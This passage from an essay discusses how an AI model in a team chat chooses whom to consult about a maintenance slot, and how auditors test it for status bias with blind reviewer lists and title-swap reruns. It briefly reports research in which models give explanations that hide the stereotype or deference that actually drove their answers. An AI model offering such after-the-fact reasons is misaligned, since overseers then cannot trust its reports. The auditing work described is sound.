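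For the migration, Omar's 12 is decisive because Saturday would win without the exaggeration. The assistant should therefore ask him how many customers use the service at each time and compare his answer with the logs. It doesn't need to check Ruth's or Sam's claims of 1. If Omar's figure drops back to 2 after this check, Lena's 10 becomes decisive and needs checking too.

Omar can use logs to show an outage's effect on customers, but Lena would have to reveal her family situation to prove her loss. A rule that counts only documented losses would therefore favour Omar. The assistant shouldn't demand medical details to choose a maintenance slot. It could instead accept a limited confirmation, such as "I have a caring commitment on Sunday night", and let Lena choose who confirms it.

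People also reveal what matters to them when they have something to lose by their choices. In Fickinger, Critch and colleagues' model, people first act for themselves and the machine learns from what they do, so misleading it means choosing something worse for oneself. If a misleading choice always loses a person at least $\beta$ and can never gain them more than $M$, they never benefit from it when $\beta$ is greater than $M$. Even a smaller loss helps. In a vote with three people and three options, making the vote itself matter to the voter cut the share of preferences that could be manipulated from a third to a ninth.

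The assistant could use this idea by asking Omar, "If the migration is on Sunday, could you take Lena's shift?" Suppose he would lose 5 by taking the shift. If a Sunday migration is really worth 12 to him, he should accept, which solves Lena's problem. If it is worth only 2, he should refuse. But he may refuse because he can't do the work, and giving up a Sunday is easier for someone without children or a second job. Fickinger and colleagues raise a similar problem with paying for votes, since willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as preference.

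### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Even if everyone is honest, Lena's 10 and Omar's 2 may not be on the same scale. Omar may never rate a loss above 3. If each of his points equaled more than four of Lena's, his loss on Saturday would be more than 8 on her scale. Added to Ruth's and Sam's losses, that would exceed Lena's 10, and Sunday would be the better choice.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can settle such comparisons, because nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. Researchers often get around this by assuming a common scale. Fickinger and colleagues, for example, assume in one model that each person's payoffs over all options add up to 1. This stops anyone from claiming an enormous stake, but it would also understate the loss of someone who really does have more at stake.

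Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by using a theory of justice to decide which interests matter and how much. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should have a say in which theory applies. The objection is even stronger for an AI assistant, because its designer would choose the theory for people in other companies who may never learn that it exists.

People make rougher comparisons all the time, however, and an assistant can help without scoring anyone's loss. It can describe a loss by its kind, how long it lasts and whether anyone can make up for it. "Lena would have to find overnight care for a relative" and "Omar would have to send his customers an extra notice" are easier to compare than 10 and 2, and easier to question. Lena might know a carer who is free on Sunday, or Omar might explain that one of his customers is a hospital.

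### Letting stakes decide whom to consult

Weighting votes by what each person stands to lose takes better account of Lena's loss, but people can gain influence by exaggerating their stakes. Authority is harder to manipulate this way, but it lets Ruth ignore Lena's loss. A middle position is to require the assistant to consult the people with more to lose and leave the decision to whoever has authority.

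Some supporters of the all-affected principle accept something like this. Fung and Gray distinguish active influence, such as voting, from passive influence, in which decision-makers must review how their choices affect other people. They acknowledge that passive influence gives people less power than a vote. They also quote the philosopher Carol Gould, who wants affected outsiders to have democratic input, "if not fully equal participation rights".

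But consultation may be empty if the people consulted have no power over the decision. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when officials ask for people's views but give no assurance that they will take those views into account. Ruth could ask Lena about Sunday, thank her and book Sunday anyway. Lena would then have revealed something about her private life for nothing. She might even feel the process was fair, as the students in the goal-setting experiment did when their opinions came too late to matter.

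Whether consultation is enough depends partly on Ruth's own stake. Suppose Ruth counts a colleague's loss at a fraction $c$ of an equal loss to herself. Saturday then costs her $1+3c$, because she loses 1 and Omar and Sam lose 3 between them, and Sunday costs her $10c$. She will choose Saturday if

$$1+3c<10c,\quad\text{that is, if } c>\tfrac{1}{7}.$$

If someone tells Ruth about Lena's loss, she needs to care about it only one-seventh as much as about her own to choose Saturday. In this case, the main problem with leaving the decision to Ruth was that she didn't know. But if Sunday were better for Ruth by 8, she would choose Saturday only if $c$ were greater than 8/7, which means caring more about her colleagues than about herself. Telling her about Lena probably wouldn't be enough.

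Consultation therefore works best when the person deciding has little to gain. If Ruth has a large personal stake, the assistant should tell her so and suggest that somebody else decide or review the choice. Many organisations already have conflict-of-interest rules for spending and hiring, and could extend them to decisions that impose a serious loss on a colleague.

Three requirements would give consultation some force in the other cases. Ruth has to hear about the effects before she chooses. If she chooses the option that imposes the largest loss, she has to give a reason that answers the objection. Lena must be able to ask someone else to review the decision before the team carries it out. These requirements make it harder for Ruth to ignore Lena, and they don't reward anyone for claiming the largest number. Lena still doesn't control the slot, and she depends partly on Ruth's goodwill.

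Inflated claims can still mislead Ruth. If she believes Omar's 12, Saturday looks worse to her however much she cares about Lena. But Ruth can ask him to explain the number, and she may know that he said the same about the last three outages.

### Consulting first, then deciding

The middle position fits the earlier procedure for deferring to Ruth, which ends with a report to her and a request for one decision. Unequal stakes call for three additions:

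1. Ask the most affected people first.
2. Until the decision, delay any step that the group can't undo.
3. If nobody has authority over the matter, return it to the group.

The assistant has to guess who is most affected before it can ask them. It can start with whoever will do the work, whoever has to be available at an unusual time and whoever would find the result hardest to reverse. For the migration, that means Lena, then Omar for his customers. It can also ask everyone else an open question, in case it has missed someone. People with little at stake often won't answer, which makes the larger problems easier to see, though silence doesn't prove that someone has nothing to lose.

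The assistant should tell Ruth how each slot would affect people, not how many prefer it. With Lena's permission, it might write: "You said you had Sunday night in mind. Lena would have to arrange overnight care for that, and she doesn't know yet whether she can. If it's Saturday, Omar would have to give his customers extra notice. You and Sam slightly prefer Sunday. Which slot do you want?" The assistant should also say which claims it has checked and which it is only passing on. Writing "three of you prefer Sunday" would be true but would encourage Ruth to treat the decision as a majority vote.

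How long the assistant should wait depends on what the group could lose. Suppose waiting a day adds 1 to the team's loss because customers get less notice. If Lena has a serious problem, learning this in time lets the group choose Saturday and reduces its total loss from 10 to 4. Waiting is then worth it if the chance that she has such a problem is more than one in six. In the meantime, the assistant can provisionally hold both slots, but it shouldn't tell customers that either is final.

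If the deadline passes and Ruth can't be reached, the assistant can make a booking that she can still change, as long as it respects Lena's right to refuse. It should choose the slot where the largest loss it knows of is smallest, and tell everyone why. If neither slot is safe to book without Ruth, it should leave the migration where it is.

Sometimes nobody has authority over the matter. For example, the team may never have settled who assigns unpopular shifts. The assistant should describe the options and their effects to all four and ask how they want to decide. They might take turns, vote, use a points budget or ask someone outside the team to arbitrate. Ideally, they should agree on a method for future cases before anyone knows which side they will be on. If they can't agree on the current case in time, the assistant should say so and ask whom they would all accept to settle it, instead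 of quietly choosing a rule for them.

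## Testing whether an assistant asks fairly

An assistant with sensible rules for choosing whom to ask can still send most of its questions to the director. To check, someone has to record what the assistant does, compare it with what it should have done, and change one feature of a conversation at a time to see what affects its choice.

### What to record

The log needs one entry for each gap, including gaps about which the assistant asked nobody. An entry for the migration might look like this:

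| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | Does the migration overlap with the backup? |
| Kind | Fact |
| What the assistant had read | The first 14 messages and the list of members |
| Addressee | Ruth, in public |
| Answer | "Saturday's fine", after six minutes |
| Uptake | The assistant booked Saturday |

The assistant can log only the gaps it noticed, so somebody also has to read a sample of threads and look for others.

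Uptake is the hardest field to fill in. Suppose the assistant plans to book Sunday, Sam says the backup runs on Saturday, and the assistant books Sunday. It may have weighed his answer or ignored it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents that supervise other agents. An agent that weighed a contribution and agreed with it can write the same thing as one that merely counted it. The paper's benchmark therefore requires a word-for-word quotation from the agent's own text and checks that the quotation is real.

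A quotation would show that the assistant mentioned Sam, but not that his answer affected the booking. A better check is to change his answer to "Sunday" and run the conversation again. If the assistant still books Sunday, Sam's answer made no difference. This tests only what the assistant does, because nobody can repeat the conversation with Ruth exactly as she was the first time.

### Comparing the counts with a blind list

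Suppose an audit covers 100 gaps. The assistant asked Ruth about 45 of them, Omar about 21, Sam about 13 and Lena about 8, and it asked nobody about the other 13. Ruth got more than half of the questions, but this doesn't prove bias, because she may have authority over more matters or have written more of the unclear messages. Equal counts wouldn't prove fairness either, because the assistant could be asking Sam about the budget and Ruth about the backup.

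The auditor therefore needs a list of who should have been asked. At least two reviewers, who don't see the assistant's choice, read each conversation up to the gap and write down whom they would ask. Letters replace the names, and job titles are removed. The reviewers need to know who may decide what, who knows what and whom the result would affect, so the auditor gives them notes such as "B runs the backup". These notes, or the tone of the messages, may reveal who the director is, so the reviewers are only partly blind.

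They will also disagree. Liu and colleagues expect low agreement between people who judge specific moves by a facilitator, because good facilitators can pursue different aims. Reviewers should be free to name several acceptable addressees, and the auditor should report how often they agreed before they discussed a case. To keep the example simple, suppose they settled on one person for each gap:

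| Reviewers chose | Assistant asked Ruth | Omar | Sam | Lena | Nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 27 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Omar | 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Sam | 9 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Lena | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

Ruth received 18 questions that the reviewers would have put to somebody else, while only two that they would have put to her went to other people. This is much stronger evidence than her share of the questions. The table also shows that the assistant often asks Ruth when it should ask Sam, whereas its most common mistake with Lena is to ask nobody.

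An auditor who looks at only one channel can't tell whether the assistant prefers directors or just prefers Ruth. To compare groups, such as managers and contractors or full-time and part-time staff, the auditor has to combine data from many channels. 100 questions in one channel involve the same few people, so they provide less evidence than 100 questions from different teams, and the analysis should account for this.

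### The title-swap test

Ruth has the most senior title, but she may also write the most and answer the fastest, so an auditor can't tell from the blind list why the assistant prefers her. To isolate the effect of the title, the auditor can run each conversation twice, swapping two speakers' titles the second time and changing nothing else. EAIR similarly varies authority while keeping the workflow identical.

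Suppose the auditor runs each of 200 different conversations between speakers A and B twice, once with A as the director and B as a contractor, and once with the roles swapped. The assistant questions either A or B in every run.

| Whom the assistant asks | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The same speaker in both runs | 140 |
| The speaker with the higher title in both runs | 42 |
| The speaker with the lower title in both runs | 18 |

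The addressee changes with the title in 60 conversations. If titles had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the 60 should split about 30 to 30. A sign test measures how far the split is from even:

$$z=\frac{42-18}{\sqrt{42+18}}=\frac{24}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 3.1.$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only two or three times in a thousand, so the result is good evidence that titles affect whom this assistant asks. The effect is moderate, however. Across all 400 runs, the assistant asked the speaker with the higher title 56% of the time and the other speaker 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19 points.

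A language model can choose a different addressee when it reads the same text twice, so a 30% rate of change after swapping titles doesn't mean the titles caused every change. The auditor should also rerun each version without swapping anything. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing medical AI agents, uses such reruns as a baseline. It also warns that a rate of change no higher than the baseline isn't evidence that the swap had no effect.

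Some algebra shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant asks A when A has the higher title, and $q$ the probability when A has the lower one. Subtracting the average rate of change in unchanged reruns from the rate with swapped titles gives

$$\bigl[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\bigr]-\bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr]=(p-q)^2.$$

Suppose that in every conversation the assistant favours one speaker, asking them 88% of the time when they have the higher title and 76% of the time when they have the lower one. Swapping the titles would then change the addressee about 60 times, about 42 towards the higher title and 18 towards the lower, as in the example. But about 57 addressees would also have changed if the conversations had been rerun without the swap, so the swap added only about three. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss the effect, which is visible in the split of 42 to 18.

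The same split could arise if the title determined whom the assistant questioned in 24 conversations and had no effect in the other 176, where 36 changes occurred by chance. Rerunning the conversations without altering them would then produce about 36 changes instead of 57. The reruns can therefore help distinguish a slight preference in all conversations from a decisive one in a few.

The test also doesn't show that the assistant was wrong to follow the title. If a written policy lets the director set the date, a question about who decides should go to whoever is the director. The auditor should therefore report each kind of gap separately. For a factual gap, the conversation can state in both runs that B handles the backup, so that any shift towards A because of A's title is a mistake. The messages must also make sense from either speaker; "I'll approve the overtime", for example, would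 sound odd from a contractor.

A test that changes only a person's job title may understate the effect of status. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tests whether models give in to wrong answers from others. The label "Expert" raised the effect by 1.9 percentage points, while an introduction describing a panel of experts raised it by 8.8. In a real channel, the assistant also sees colleagues thank Ruth, defer to her and ask for her approval.

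Real audits must also account for runs in which the assistant asks nobody. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) asked six models to settle disputes, such as which of two injured people should get the only sleeping bag after a disaster. Occupations and medical reports affected both whom the models favoured and how often they refused to choose. Lee found that leaving out the refusals could even reverse the direction of an estimated effect. An auditor should likewise count "asked nobody" as an outcome, because a title might affect whether the assistant asks at all.

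In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models judge call-centre employees' work from 3,000 real transcripts. They varied details that should not matter, such as whether the employee was a "Trainee" or a "Senior Advisor". Across all these details, the models' yes-or-no judgements changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons, depending on the model. Instructions to be fair helped only a little. The models judged one person rather than choosing between two, so these rates don't predict how often a title would change whom an assistant questions.

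### Varying length, order and reply speed

The same method works for other features that might favour Ruth:

| Feature | What the auditor changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | Pads one speaker's messages without adding information, then the other's | Facts, titles and number of messages |
| Message order | Exchanges two messages that don't respond to each other | Wording and authors |
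| Reply speed | Exchanges the two speakers' usual reply times | Wording, titles and order |

The version that varies reply speed should have no deadline, because preferring a quick colleague can be reasonable when time is short. It needs as much care as the title swap. Information about an employee's past performance had the largest effect in the call-centre study, changing up to 16.4% of judgements, and an assistant's records of colleagues' replies are also a kind of performance history.

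The order of options can affect a model's choices far more than chance variation does. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports an audit of twelve models, most of them built or tuned to pick an answer from a list instead of writing text. Swapping the first two options changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the topic. Repeating the test with the items in a different sequence changed only about 0.5%. An assistant that picks its addressee from a list of members could have the same weakness, so the auditor should vary the order of that list as well as the order of messages. If the list order matters, the designer can shuffle it before each choice.

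Test results also depend on the assistant's settings. One model changed 40% to 67% of its answers when it reasoned first, compared with 18% to 27% when it didn't. An auditor should therefore test the assistant with the settings the team uses, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also show that a preference can go undetected when a model declines to choose. The commercial model Jev declined to choose in 99.5% of the ambiguous cases, so its bias score was close to zero. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave "can't tell" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the cook 0.00. An assistant that rarely asks questions could look fair for the same reason. An auditor who can see the assistant's probabilities may be able to tell whom it would have asked.

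Testing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. In two of the five models that could be analysed this way, the effect of an occupation in Lee's sleeping-bag dispute depended on whether there was a medical report, but in opposite directions. Ruth's title might similarly matter only when she writes first. Testing every combination of title, length, order and speed takes 16 versions of each conversation, or 3,200 runs for 200 conversations without repeats.

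### Five measures and their blind spots

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | One person's questions divided by all questions | Who should have been asked |
| Variance of turns | Average squared difference between each person's number of turns and the group's mean | Why someone is quiet; it also rises with the total number of turns |
| Answer rate | Answers received in time divided by questions asked | Whether people answered frankly, and anyone the assistant never asked |
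| Uptake | Answers that changed the next step divided by answers received | Whether a change was an improvement |
| Spread of reported experience | How much members of a group differ in how heard or comfortable they felt | Whether everyone was equally unhappy |

The variance of turn counts is easy to misread because it can rise with the total number of turns even when each person's share stays the same. If four people take 5, 4, 1 and 0 turns, the variance is 4.25. If they take 10, 8, 2 and 0, it is 17.

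This affects some published results. In the smaller of their two studies, Parisi and colleagues report a variance of 1.75 for groups with Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator and 2.51 for groups with Claude 4.5 Haiku. But the Gemini groups also took fewer turns on average, 10.3 compared with 12.4. Scaling the Haiku groups' turns down to 10.3 while keeping the same shares would reduce their variance to about 1.73, so the difference in variance is no evidence that Gemini made participation more even. Comparing members' shares of the turns instead of the number of turns they took avoids this problem.

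An auditor also has to read the measures together. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth and Sam 20 factual questions each, and both answer 15. Their shares and answer rates are equal, but if 12 of Ruth's answers change what the assistant does and only three of Sam's do, the assistant may be consulting Sam only to appear fair. The auditor should then check whose answers were right, since ignoring a wrong answer isn't unfair. Ratings can't replace these counts, because people can feel more included without participating more.

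### Why the assistant's own reasons are weak evidence

An auditor could also ask the assistant why it chose Ruth, but its reply may sound fair even if the choice was not. In *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026) studied 66 students in 24 groups, who had to divide the rooms and rent of a shared flat. A language model directed two robots at the table. At each turn it decided whether to intervene, which robot should speak and whom to address, and it wrote a reason for its decision.

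Spitale and colleagues describe the 610 reasons as predominantly about fairness, but their counts don't support this:

| Theme of the reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Managing agreement | 202 |
| Balancing participation | 167 |
| Highlighting negotiation goals | 152 |
| Maintaining the interaction | 59 |
| Understanding the state of the conversation | 30 |

Of the 167 reasons about participation, 91 concerned waiting for people to finish their thoughts. Of the reasons about negotiation goals, 44 were calls for equity or fair prices. Even if all the participation reasons count as fairness, adding these 44 gives 211, or about 35% of the total.

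The researchers recorded whether a robot addressed the whole group or an individual, but not which individual. They also didn't compare the reasons the model gave with the outcome of each conversation. The model could therefore have written that it wanted to balance participation but addressed the most talkative student every time, and their analysis wouldn't have revealed it. They don't claim to know how the model reached its decisions.

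Other research gives more direct reasons to doubt models' explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype that had influenced them. Joswin and colleagues describe a small model that replaced specific technical criteria with a vague justification after a hint from an authority. An assistant that defers to Ruth might likewise give a reason that makes its deference look sensible.

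*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations do help people predict what it will do. But it also gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned more than $50,000 and cited occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race and marital status but not their occupation, the model reversed its prediction.

An auditor can test whether the reason an assistant gives for questioning someone is the real one. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests legal reasoning this way by replacing the legal authority a model has to apply and checking whether its verdict changes. If the assistant says, "I asked Ruth because she knows the backup schedule," the auditor can edit the thread so that only Sam knows it. If the assistant still asks Ruth, it probably didn't choose her for her knowledge.

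### What participants should see and contest

Lena can't contest a choice she doesn't know about. For any gap that affects her, she should be able to see whether the assistant asked her and why or why not. The explanation should give the rule and the recorded facts behind the choice, because a justification that the model writes afterwards isn't enough. For example, it could read, "The assistant asks people on the shift list about shifts, and you aren't on the list."

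When the assistant explains why it didn't question someone, it should also give every reason that would have been enough by itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which concerns explanations of denied requests, points out that fixing one reason doesn't help if another would still lead to a refusal. Suppose the assistant passed over Lena because she wasn't on the shift list and because it doesn't message people outside their working hours. If it mentions only the list, she could have her name added and still not be asked about Sunday.

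Lena also needs to know who set each rule. The vendor may have chosen the default, while an administrator set the working hours and Ruth wrote the shift list. Lena should be able to correct a mistake about herself directly. If she objects to a rule, her complaint should go to whoever set the rule. If that was Ruth, someone else should be available to review the complaint. If the choice of slot is still open, the assistant should pass on Lena's answer before Ruth decides.

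When Lena suspects that her title was the reason, the auditor can rerun that conversation many times with the titles swapped. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a similar check that estimates how much protected attributes moved each applicant's score and flags for human review any decisions they changed. Correcting the scores reduced the disparity between groups but didn't remove it, because measures of merit still partly reflected those attributes. Hiding titles from the assistant could fail in the same way, since slow replies may reveal who works part-time.

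The log may show that Lena objected privately, so each member should see only the entries about themselves, plus group totals that don't identify anyone. Managers shouldn't use the answer rates to judge Sam's work, because that would turn a record meant to protect him into a way to monitor him.

### Existing audits and workplace rules

None of the audits described here measures whom an assistant questions in a group. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Mayilvaghanan and colleagues cite, is a related law. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Failing to ask Lena about a shift would rarely fall under it, especially if Ruth makes the final decision.

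The European Union's AI Act classes some workplace systems as high-risk, including those that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or evaluate their performance. Asking Sam a question probably isn't allocating a task, but using the assistant's log to assess him would come much closer to a high-risk use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. Neither law sets a standard for how an assistant should divide its questions.

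A team could borrow a rule of thumb from American hiring practice. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example with the blind list, the assistant asked Ruth in 90% of the cases where the reviewers chose her, but asked Sam in only 48% of the cases where they chose him, just over half of Ruth's rate. The guidelines concern race, sex and ethnic group, so Sam couldn't rely on them, but his team could agree to review the assistant's rules whenever a ratio falls below four-fifths.
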